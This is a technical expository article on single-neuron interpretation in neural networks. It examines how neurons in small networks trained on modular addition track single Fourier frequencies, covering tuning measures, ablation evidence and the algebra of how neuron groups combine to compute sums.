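# Single-neuron interpretation in neural networks: when individual units correspond to interpretable frequencies and when they do not

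## What it means for a neuron to be interpretable

Single-neuron interpretation explains what an artificial neural network computes by assigning a meaning to each of its neurons. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, and no programmer decides what any part of the network should represent. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, have to work that out afterwards. The neuron is an obvious unit to start with, but it remains unsettled whether it is the right one. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) lists whether individual neurons match single concepts as a fundamental question in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

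The evidence on whether individual neurons are interpretable is mixed. In small networks that learn modular addition (adding on a clock face), most neurons follow a wave of a single frequency, and a few lines of trigonometry describe them. In image and language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice of nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one by zero. In the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the neurons sit in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding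 AI from the Inside*, write as

output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the block's input vector and σ is the nonlinearity. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and each column of W₂ holds one neuron's output weights.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 5. These activations are the coordinates of a point in a space whose axes are the neurons. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the third gives a value of 5.2 along one direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in one neuron or along some other direction. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features.

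*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemanticity, which is a property of a neuron, from distributed representation, which is a property of a feature whose direction mixes several neurons. That direction may combine two to five neurons, a tenth of the layer, or the whole layer. Polysemanticity and distributed representation often occur together because a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition).

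Any space has many possible sets of axes, and the reason to pay special attention to the neuron axes is the nonlinearity. Without σ, the block only multiplies by W₁ and then by W₂. One could rotate the space between the two matrices and undo the rotation inside W₂, which would change the values on the axes but give the same output on every input. ReLU rules this out because it acts on each neuron separately. Applied to the pair (1, −1), it returns (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, to about (1.41, 0), then passed through ReLU and rotated back, the result is (1, −1), so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes.

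A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from rotated ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes this a precondition for interpreting individual neurons, because without it there is no reason to expect features to lie along the axes, and the word "neuron" has no meaning. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to look for features along the axes but does not guarantee finding them.

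The residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each block adds its output, is the standard counterexample. No nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one by one, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* does not call them neurons. Training can still make some coordinates stand out, even though the architecture treats them all alike. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) observed this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and tentatively attributed it to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained small language models with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not do this rescaling, and the effect disappeared.

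### Two old positions

The best-known form of the single-unit view is the "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception, which the British neurophysiologist Horace Barlow proposed in 1972. On this account, a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the many high-level neurons. Each of these neurons stands for a pattern of outside events about as complex as what a word names, and rapid firing means high certainty that the pattern is present. Interpreting a neuron would then mean identifying the one pattern it stands for. The doctrine is milder than the folklore idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that stands for one person, because it holds that even a simple scene activates several neurons at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts later experiments that gave the view some support by damaging,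 silencing or stimulating face-selective neurons and showing that these cells play a causal part in the perception of faces.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter of the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*, contrasted local schemes, with one unit per entity, with distributed ones, where each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky supported the distributed scheme in another chapter, and his *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) turned it into an explicit hypothesis about concepts. He reasoned that traditional symbolic programs get their power from complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings, but a network's units perform only very simple operations, so their meanings cannot be as simple as those of words. His example was a model that forms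 English past tenses, in which the verb "go" is a large pattern over phonetic features, such as a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Smolensky's units do represent something, but at a finer grain than everyday concepts. A neuron that tracks one frequency of a wave fits this description well, since the variable it tracks is exact but ordinary language has no word for it.

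### Modular addition and its frequencies

Modular addition means computing (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, where p = 12, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The task suits interpretability research because networks small enough to inspect weight by weight can learn it, and the right answer has a known mathematical structure. Researchers have reverse-engineered several such networks, including a transformer that adds modulo 113.

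*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses one of the simplest networks trained on modular addition, (a + b) mod p, with 24 hidden neurons and p = 67. Each neuron has an input weight for every possible value of a and of b. The network adds the two weights in each neuron, applies ReLU, and uses the 24 activations to compute a score, or logit, for each of the 67 candidate answers. Networks of this kind often show grokking, in which they abruptly go from memorising the training examples to solving unseen ones, long after they have fitted the training data. The weights look like noise at the start of training, but by the end each neuron's weight rises and falls several times as the input runs from 0 to 66.

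The discrete Fourier transform makes such a pattern precise. Write one neuron's input weights as a list w(0), w(1), …, w(p − 1). For odd p, any such list equals a constant plus a sum of waves:

w(n) = c + Σ Aₖ cos(2πkn/p − φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

The frequency k is the number of full waves that fit as n runs from 0 to p, so each step in n turns the wave by an angle of 2πk/p. The amplitude Aₖ is the wave's height, and the phase φₖ is its horizontal shift, expressed as an angle. Frequencies above p/2 are redundant, because at whole numbers a wave of frequency p − k takes the same values as some wave of frequency k. For p = 67, that leaves 33 frequencies.

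To find how much of frequency k a list contains, multiply it by a cosine and by a sine of that frequency and add up:

Cₖ = (2/p) Σ w(n) cos(2πkn/p)
Sₖ = (2/p) Σ w(n) sin(2πkn/p)
Aₖ = √(Cₖ² + Sₖ²)

The phase is the angle whose cosine is Cₖ/Aₖ and whose sine is Sₖ/Aₖ. As a check, take p = 5 and the list 2, 0.62, −1.62, −1.62, 0.62. At frequency 1, the products with the cosine add up to 5, so C₁ = 2. The products with the sine cancel, so the amplitude is 2 and the phase is 0. At frequency 2, the cosine and sine sums are both zero, so the list is a single wave of frequency 1.

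### How closely a neuron follows one frequency

Pearce and colleagues grouped neurons by the frequency with the largest coefficient. In the network they show in most detail, the groups had frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26, and other training runs gave different frequencies. This method assigns every neuron to a group, however weakly it is tuned, so showing that neurons are tuned to single frequencies also requires measuring how strongly each one is tuned.

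One measure is the share of energy at the top frequency. The energy of a wave is its squared amplitude, and the share is the largest Aₖ² divided by the sum of them all. Because waves of different frequencies do not overlap in this sum, the result is also the fraction of the list's variance that the top frequency explains, provided one leaves out the constant c. The other measure is the inverse participation ratio. It takes the energy share of every frequency, squares each share, and adds them:

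ratio = Σ (Aₖ²)² / (Σ Aₖ²)²

A neuron with amplitude 3 at one frequency and 1 at another has energies of 9 and 1, so the top share is 9/10 = 0.90. The ratio is 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82. A neuron with a single frequency scores 1 on both measures, and one that spreads its energy evenly over 33 frequencies scores about 0.03 on both.

In between, the measures can disagree. If a neuron has half its energy at the top frequency and the other half at one further frequency, the top share and the ratio are both 0.50. If the other half is spread evenly over ten frequencies, the top share is still 0.50, but the ratio drops to about 0.28. The share is easier to explain, while the ratio also depends on how the remaining energy is distributed.

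Scores also depend on whether one measures weights or activations, so a score from one network's weights is not directly comparable to a score from another's activations. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron is a pure cosine, the input has a top share of 1. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave, which adds waves at even multiples of the original frequency and lowers the top share of the output to about 0.84.

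### Four questions for every case

A high score establishes how a neuron is tuned. Hu and colleagues argue, from decades of similar trouble in neuroscience, that what a component represents, whether the system uses it, what job it does and how it combines with other components all need separate evidence. For single neurons this comes down to four questions:

1. Is the neuron tuned to one variable, so that its activation follows that variable and little else?
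2. Does changing its activation change the network's output in the way the interpretation predicts?
3. Does the neuron carry the variable by itself, or only as one member of a group?
4. Does the neuron's own axis describe the layer better than an arbitrary direction would?

A neuron's tuning alone does not show whether it has the predicted effect. If a perfectly tuned neuron has output weights of zero, nothing downstream can depend on it. Subtler cases occur in trained networks. One small network that Pearce and colleagues trained began to generalise and then went back to memorising, even though it still had periodic weights. Hu and colleagues cite work on image networks in which a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance to the task, but they also cite work in which manipulating interpretable units did change behaviour.

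The usual tests are ablation, which removes a neuron or fixes its activation at a constant, and steering, which sets the activation to a chosen value. Neither is foolproof. When researchers ablated attention heads, another component of transformers, later parts of the network partly compensated, by amounts that varied with the input. A component can therefore contribute to the output even when ablating it has little effect.

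Tuning also says little about whether a neuron can do the job alone. Pearce and colleagues trained a network of just five hidden neurons on inputs that already lay on a circle, and it added modulo 67 with perfect accuracy. All five neurons have the same frequency, with phases spread evenly around the circle, so each one's input weights have a top share of 1. Yet no single neuron can add. A ReLU activation is never negative, and all it does is scale that neuron's fixed list of output weights, so on its own the neuron ranks the same answer first whenever it is active, whatever a and b are. The sum of the five is what works. For a version with squaring in place of ReLU, Pearce and colleagues prove that with five or more evenly spaced neurons the terms that depend on individual phases cancel. What remains, for a candidate answer c, is proportional to

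cos²(π(a − b)/p) · cos(2π(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c equals (a + b) mod p.

Neurons with identical tuning scores can also differ in whether their axes are better tuned than other directions. Suppose two neurons have input weights cos x and sin x, where x = 2πkn/p. Both have a top share of 1. Any direction between them, at angle α, has weights cos α cos x + sin α sin x = cos(x − α). This is the same frequency with a shifted phase, so its top share is also 1. By this measure, the two neurons are no better than any other pair of axes in their plane. If the neurons instead have different frequencies, say 4 and 7, each still has a top share of 1, but the direction halfway between them has a top share of only 0.5. In this case, the neuron axes are better tuned than the alternative.

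## A transformer that adds modulo 113

The original evidence for single-frequency neurons comes from a small transformer that adds modulo 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the model and used its weights and activations to work out how it gets its answers. They wanted to explain grokking, but to do so they had to examine all 512 neurons closely, and most turned out to follow a single frequency.

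The network has one layer and receives three tokens (the numbers a and b and an equals sign). At the equals sign, it outputs a logit for each of the 113 candidate answers c. An embedding table turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads move information from a and b to the position of the equals sign. An MLP with 512 ReLU neurons processes the information at that position, and a final matrix converts the result into logits.

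There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs (a, b). Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 passes and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours solutions with small weights. The network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 passes but generalised to the others only after around 10,000. Networks of this kind never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

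### How the network adds

The method treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, each unit turns a clock hand by w = 2πk/113. Turning the hand by wa and then by wb leaves it at w(a + b). Another 113 units would turn it through k full circles, back to where it was, so its angle depends only on the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

The embedding table represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) at each frequency w it uses. This step is easy because the table has a separate row for every number and could hold any function of a. The table uses surprisingly few frequencies. Of the 56 possible, only six have sizeable weight in the table, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) matter later in the network. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier account of the same network, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) could not explain why the sixth, 31, is there.

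The next step combines the two inputs, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The right-hand sides contain products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Weighting and adding the waves cannot produce these products, so the network uses two of its nonlinear parts to compute them.

The first is attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from a and from b. The weight on a is very nearly 0.5 plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Multiplying a copied wave in a by this weight therefore gives a product of a wave in a and a wave in b. Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two copy the same information with opposite weights, so their varying parts cancel and they only make the original waves larger.

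The second is ReLU. Nanda and Lieberum give an approximation that shows how it multiplies:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

Because ReLU bends at zero, a change in a has more effect for some values of b than for others. The last term captures that dependence.

The final step compares the sum with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

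For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can supply them. The logit for c is then a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure Fourier multiplication. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) attributes the now common name "Clock" to Zhong and colleagues, who also found the "Pizza", an alternative algorithm for the same task.

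### Why five frequencies are better than one

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113 and the cosine equals 1 at every frequency. A single frequency would therefore rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113 and the wave is almost back at its peak.

Other frequencies lower that answer's total score. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two cosines nearly cancel. An answer wrong by 16 is harder to exclude, since it scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.6. This wider margin matters in training because the loss keeps falling as the network puts more probability on the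 right answer, even when that answer already ranks first.

### What the neurons respond to

Nanda and colleagues treated each neuron's activation as a function of both inputs, a and b, which gives a grid of 113 × 113 values. They then approximated the grid with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, w. This polynomial is a weighted sum of a constant, the four single-input waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a with a wave in b. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), such a polynomial explains over 85% of the variance. The share of variance explained is a two-input version of the top share, measured on activations.

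The neuron count does not seem sensitive to the exact choice of an 85% threshold. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, repeated the analysis on the same trained network and also counted 433 neurons, with scores between 93% and 100%. These scores are somewhat high because the calculation excludes products of waves with two different frequencies from the total, but any threshold from 85% to 93% gives the same count on this measure.

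The neurons' output weights are also organised by frequency. Nanda and colleagues sorted the 433 neurons into five groups by frequency and examined the matrix that maps neuron activations to logits. As a function of the candidate answer c, each group's weights contain only a sine and a cosine at that group's frequency. For example, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 affect the logits only through cos(wc) and sin(wc) with k = 14. A neuron's frequency therefore describes both what it responds to and what it contributes to the output.

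It is still possible to overstate what such a neuron represents. Nanda and Lieberum approximate the activation of one neuron, number 0, by the following formula, with w at frequency 42:

109 − 39(cos wa + cos wb) − 76(sin wa + sin wb) + 36(cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb) − 10 cos wa cos wb + 38 sin wa sin wb

This explains over 90% of the neuron's variance, so the neuron is certainly tuned to frequency 42. But most of the variation comes from the terms in a alone and in b alone, which say nothing about the sum. The products can be rewritten as

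36 sin(w(a + b)) − 24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b))

The algorithm needs the first two terms, but the third depends on the difference of the inputs, which doesn't help with addition. The neuron is typical in this respect. Balcells found that waves in a + b account for only about 10–20% of the variation in the neurons' activations, but almost all of the variation in the logits.

### The sum lies along a direction

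The network recovers the sum by combining many neurons of the same frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix from neurons to logits uses almost exactly ten directions, two for each key frequency. What remains of the matrix after subtracting them has less than 0.55% of its size. At frequency 14, the activity along one of these directions is

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

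plus small terms. The two coefficients are almost equal and opposite, as the identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires. Across the ten directions, a single sine or cosine of w(a + b) explains between 93% and 98% of the variance.

The unwanted terms disappear by the same kind of cancellation as in the five-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues. Suppose each neuron receives cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ) plus a constant, where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. ReLU adds a product of the two waves, and

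cos(wa − φ) cos(wb − φ) = ½ cos(w(a + b) − 2φ) + ½ cos(w(a − b))

The single-input waves have phase φ, the sum wave has phase 2φ, and the difference wave does not depend on φ. With enough evenly spaced phases and a weight of cos(2φ) on each neuron, the single-input and difference waves cancel and a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) remains. Weights of sin(2φ) give sin(w(a + b)). Neuron 0 fits the phase-doubling pattern well. By the formula above, its single-input waves have a phase of about 243°. Doubling that and subtracting a full turn predicts a sum-wave phase of 126°, and the actual phase is 124°.

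How well the neuron axes describe this layer depends on the variable. They separate frequencies well, since a single frequency supplies over 85% of the variance along a neuron's axis. A random direction across the 433 neurons would mix all five groups. If every neuron varied equally strongly, frequency 41, which has the largest group, would supply on average only a third of the variance along such a direction. Within one group this advantage vanishes, because all the neurons share a frequency. Some directions within the group also represent cos(w(a + b)), the quantity that determines the answer, far better than any of the neurons examined here.

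### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses these frequencies and directions by replacing or removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss, which is the average of −log(probability of the right answer). The intact network has a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability it assigns to the right answer is typically within about one part in four million of 1. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

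Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values of their single-frequency formulas raised the loss by 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and did not change accuracy. A second test kept only the parts of the activations that follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. This removed most of the neurons' variation but lowered the original loss by 77%, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. The removed terms are apparently a by-product of multiplying with ReLU, and they do a little harm because they cancel imperfectly in the real network.

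Two further tests concerned the ten directions. Keeping only the activity along them halved the loss, to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Removing that activity and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. This last result is the most persuasive of the set because it shows that the network needs the ten directions. The other results are changes to an already tiny loss, and they show that the network can do without whatever the formulas leave out.

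All of these tests operate on many neurons at once. None of them sets one neuron to a chosen value and checks that the logits move as its frequency predicts, so the causal evidence is about frequencies and groups. Balcells came a little closer to the neuron level by removing each group's contribution to the logits in turn, starting from a loss of 0.0000002:

| Frequency of the group | Neurons | Loss without the group |
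|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 0.00020 |
| 35 | 93 | 0.00046 |
| 41 | 145 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 87 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 64 | 0.024 |
| No single frequency | 79 | 0.0000011 |

Removing any of the five tuned groups multiplies the loss by roughly a thousand or more. The absolute increase is small, since a loss of 0.024 still corresponds to a probability of about 98% on the right answer. The remaining four frequencies can usually separate the right answer from the wrong ones, though by a smaller margin. The number of neurons in a group is a poor guide to its importance. Frequency 41 has more than twice as many neurons as frequency 52, but removing it raises the loss less than a tenth as much.

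### The other 79 neurons

Nanda and colleagues do not explain the 79 neurons that fall below the 85% threshold. They left these neurons unchanged when they replaced the 433 tuned neurons with formulas, so the 3% result does not test any explanation of the 79. The appendices cover the attention heads in detail and plot several more periodic neurons, but do not return to this group.

In a footnote to the earlier write-up, Nanda and Lieberum describe a sixth cluster of neurons that belongs to no particular frequency and is active on every input. They were unsure what the network gains from it. Balcells found the same cluster and noted that its neurons still respond to the five key frequencies, but no single frequency dominates as one does in the other clusters.

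These neurons are always active, which helps explain why they lack a clean frequency. ReLU has no effect on a neuron whose weighted sum of inputs is always positive, so the neuron passes that sum on unchanged. A set of such neurons therefore has no privileged basis, because one could rotate its axes and compensate in the output weights without changing the logits. These neurons also cannot multiply waves, although they can pass on products that the attention heads have already made.

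Removing the 79 neurons raises the loss about fivefold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, far less than removing any tuned group does. When Nanda and colleagues set the skip connection (the path that carries information around the MLP unchanged) to zero, the loss rose by a similar amount, to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy stayed the same. They judged the skip connection unimportant enough to ignore. By that standard, the 79 neurons are a minor gap in the explanation of how the network adds, though a larger one in any claim about its neurons, since they make up 15% of the layer.

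### Other training runs and another task

Nanda and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on other networks. Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, had three or four key frequencies each. One had 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies from the logits again made the network worse than guessing. The algorithm also appeared in two-layer transformers and with the moduli 53 and 109, though the fit was looser in some cases. For one network trained on 80% of the pairs, cosines at its two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues report how well the directions fit in these extra networks but don't count the single-frequency neurons, so the figure of 433 out of 512 describes one trained network.

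The network failed to generalise when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. They speculate that Fourier multiplication needs a computation spread over many neurons, and that this penalty hinders it by concentrating the computation in a few. They did not test this explanation directly, but it agrees with the cancellation described above, which requires several neurons with different phases at each frequency.

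Nguyen provides a second count of neurons, from a transformer of the same design trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear structure. Nguyen found the same when the inputs were in their ordinary order. None of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its energy at one frequency, and on average a neuron's strongest frequency held about 5% of its energy.

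However, relabeling the numbers turns multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. When Nguyen ordered the inputs by exponent, 496 of the 512 neurons (96.9%) passed the 85% threshold, with an average top share of 92.5%. Only the input labels had changed between the two analyses, not the neurons. A low tuning score can therefore mean either that the neuron does not correspond to a simple variable or that the researcher measured it against the wrong one.

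## A two-layer network in which every neuron is a cosine

Single neurons are easier to study in a two-layer network than in the transformer that adds modulo 113, where 79 neurons have no clear frequency and the attention heads do part of the multiplication. A two-layer network has no attention heads, and its logits, as in the small networks of Pearce and colleagues, are sums of the neurons' activations times their output weights. A formula for a neuron's weights therefore also gives its effect on the output.

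### Weights written by hand

One can write down weights that solve the task without any training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network that squares each neuron's total input instead of applying ReLU. Every neuron has a frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, and three lists of weights:

weight for input a: cos(wa − φ₁)
weight for input b: cos(wb − φ₂)
weight for answer c: cos(wc − φ₃)

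The phases are random, except that φ₃ must equal φ₁ + φ₂. Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces several terms, including a wave in a + b with phase φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying that wave by the output weight gives a term in cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases cancel. Every other term keeps some combination of φ₁ and φ₂, so these terms largely average out over many neurons. A wider network repeats the same frequencies with new phases, which improves the averaging but adds no new features.

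Gromov then trained networks of this design and compared them with the formula. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than networks with the handwritten weights, presumably because learned phases can cancel better than random ones.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, objected that Gromov had shown only that the trained weights are roughly single-frequency, which does not establish that the network uses this algorithm. The objection is slightly too strong, because the trained networks also approximately satisfied a separate prediction about the relation between the phases. But Gromov did not alter the trained weights to test whether that relation matters.

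*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the handwritten weights to sums of several numbers. The width needed for perfect accuracy grew exponentially with the number of terms in the sum, because expanding the activation produces exponentially more unwanted cross-terms, which take more neurons to cancel. The paper also covered multiplication, using the relabelling by discrete logarithms that Nguyen later applied to a transformer.

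### What training produces

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23. Unlike Gromov's design, it uses the same input weights for a and for b, so each neuron has 23 input weights and 23 output weights. They trained it on all 529 pairs, because they wanted clean weights to study and not a test of generalisation. In the trained network, each neuron's weights follow

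input weight for n: A cos(wn − φ)
output weight for c: B cos(wc − 2φ)

The two lists share a frequency, and the output phase is twice the input phase. When He and colleagues plotted the output phase against twice the input phase, all 512 neurons fell on the diagonal. Four numbers (k, φ, A and B) can therefore summarize a neuron's 46 weights.

Across the network, all 11 possible frequencies occur, the phases within each frequency group are spread evenly around the circle, and the neurons have nearly the same amplitude. A neuron's final frequency depends on a competition between frequencies during training.

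The published evidence for the cosine shape consists of Fourier coefficients for ten neurons, cosine fits for three, and a statement that the pattern holds for all 512. It does not include a tuning score for each neuron. The cosines also cannot be quite exact, because training with ReLU adds small waves at multiples of the main frequency. In an online walkthrough with the same title, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the wave at three times the main frequency at a ninth of the main wave's strength, and the wave at five times at a twenty-fifth. If these are amplitudes, the main frequency's share of the input weights would still be about 98.6%.

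### One neuron's contribution

ReLU makes the algebra awkward, so He and colleagues analysed the learned weights with squaring in its place. The neuron's total input is

A cos(wa − φ) + A cos(wb − φ) = 2A cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)

Squaring this, and using 2cos²u = 1 + cos 2u, gives the activation:

2A² cos²(w(a − b)/2) [1 + cos(w(a + b) − 2φ)]

Multiplying by the output weight, B cos(wc − 2φ), gives the neuron's contribution to the logit for c:

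A²B cos²(w(a − b)/2) [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc − 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) − 4φ)]

The useful term is cos(w(a + b − c)), which peaks at the right answer whatever the neuron's phase φ. The other two terms in the bracket depend on φ and act as noise. The factor in front depends on the difference between the inputs and scales the whole contribution.

The formulas also show why the output phase is doubled. For a given difference a − b, the activation is largest when w(a + b) equals 2φ, up to a multiple of 2π, and the output weight is largest when wc equals 2φ. The neuron is therefore most active when the sum a + b matches the answer c that it raises most.

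On its own, however, such a neuron does not reliably indicate the sum. For example, suppose a neuron has frequency 1, φ = 3π/23, and its largest output weight at answer 3. The pair 17 + 9 equals 3 modulo 23 and gives an activation of 0.85A². The pair 3 + 3 equals 6 but gives 3.37A², so the neuron raises the logit for 3 about four times as much for this pair, where 3 is wrong, as for the first, where it is right. This happens because the factor in front is 1 for equal inputs but only 0.21 for inputs that differ by 8.

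The network combines its neurons by what He and colleagues describe as majority voting, although each neuron always votes for the same answer, as in the five-neuron network of Pearce and colleagues.

### From many neurons to one answer

Suppose that N neurons share a frequency and that their phases are evenly spread. The terms containing 2φ and 4φ then add up to zero, while the useful term is the same in every neuron. The group contributes

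N A²B cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logit for c, the same form that Pearce and colleagues derived for their single-frequency network. The factor in front contains no phase, so averaging over phases cannot remove it. Writing the squared cosine as ½ + ½ cos(w(a − b)) and multiplying out gives

N A²B [½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))]

The group therefore supports the right answer and, half as strongly, the answers 2a and 2b. With Gromov's weights, the terms for 2a and 2b contain the phase difference φ₁ − φ₂, which varies from neuron to neuron, so these terms average out. In the network of He and colleagues, both inputs share one phase, so the difference is always zero and the terms remain.

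The last step is to sum over the frequencies. For a whole number z, the sum of cos(2πkz/p) over all frequencies k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 if z is a multiple of p, and −½ otherwise. This turns each of the three waves into a single spike on a flat background. For p = 23, the spike has a height of 11 and the background is at −0.5.

In their walkthrough, He and colleagues use 17 + 9 as an example. The right answer is 26 − 23 = 3. The two extra peaks are at 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves 11, and at 2 × 9 = 18. In units of N A²B/2, the scores are as follows:

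| Candidate answer | From a + b | From 2a | From 2b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 10.5 |
| 11 | −0.5 | 5.5 | −0.25 | 4.75 |
| 18 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Any other | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The right answer leads by 5.75, or p/4, for every pair of different inputs. If the inputs are equal, the three spikes coincide and the right answer scores 22. The extra peaks barely lower the right answer's probability, because turning logits into probabilities exaggerates differences. If one unit in the table corresponds to one unit of logit, the right answer has a probability of 99.3%. Doubling the scale raises that to 99.998%.

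All the unrelated wrong answers have exactly the same score, unlike in the transformer that adds modulo 113, because this network uses every frequency.

### Replacing ReLU after training

The derivation uses squaring, but the network was trained with ReLU. To test whether this substitution is valid, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network, without retraining, and measured the accuracy again.

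| Function applied by each neuron | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (as trained) | 100% | 0.00000001 |
| Absolute value of x | 100% | 0.000 |
| x² | 100% | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 100% | 0.00003 |
| x⁸ | 100% | 0.051 |
| eˣ | 100% | 0.00065 |
| x | 4.1% | 4.25 |
| x³ | 3.6% | 3.89 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 4.3% and a loss of 3.14, so the network is useless with x or x³. These two functions are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The absolute value, x², x⁴ and x⁸ are even, so the sign of the input makes no difference. ReLU and eˣ are mixtures of an even part and an odd part. For ReLU, the split is

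ReLU(x) = ½x + ½|x|

The doubled phase explains why only the even part of the activation function matters. Adding half a turn to φ reverses the sign of a neuron's total input for every a and b, but it leaves the output weights unchanged because it adds a full turn to 2φ. In an evenly spread group, each neuron has an approximate partner half a turn away, with the opposite input and the same output weights. The partners' activations cancel if the activation function is odd and add up if it is even. For two ReLU partners with inputs x and −x, the activations sum to |x|, because one neuron is active when x is positive and the other when x is negative.

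The result supports the use of squaring in the derivation. It also shows that the ½x part of a ReLU neuron's response cancels in the sum over an evenly spread group of neurons. Recording from one neuron would not show which part of its response the network uses.

### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues dealt with ReLU directly, in a transformer that adds modulo 59. Its attention was fixed at one half for every token, so its 512 neurons behaved almost like those of a two-layer network. The transformer used four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). For most neurons, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the total input and over 98% of the variance in the output weights. The output phase was again about twice the input phase.

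A neuron's total input is again a product of cos(w(a − b)/2) and cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ). The size of the first factor is the same for every neuron in the group, so one can take it outside the ReLU. What remains is a sum, over the neurons of one frequency, of values of the function

h(φ) = ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ)

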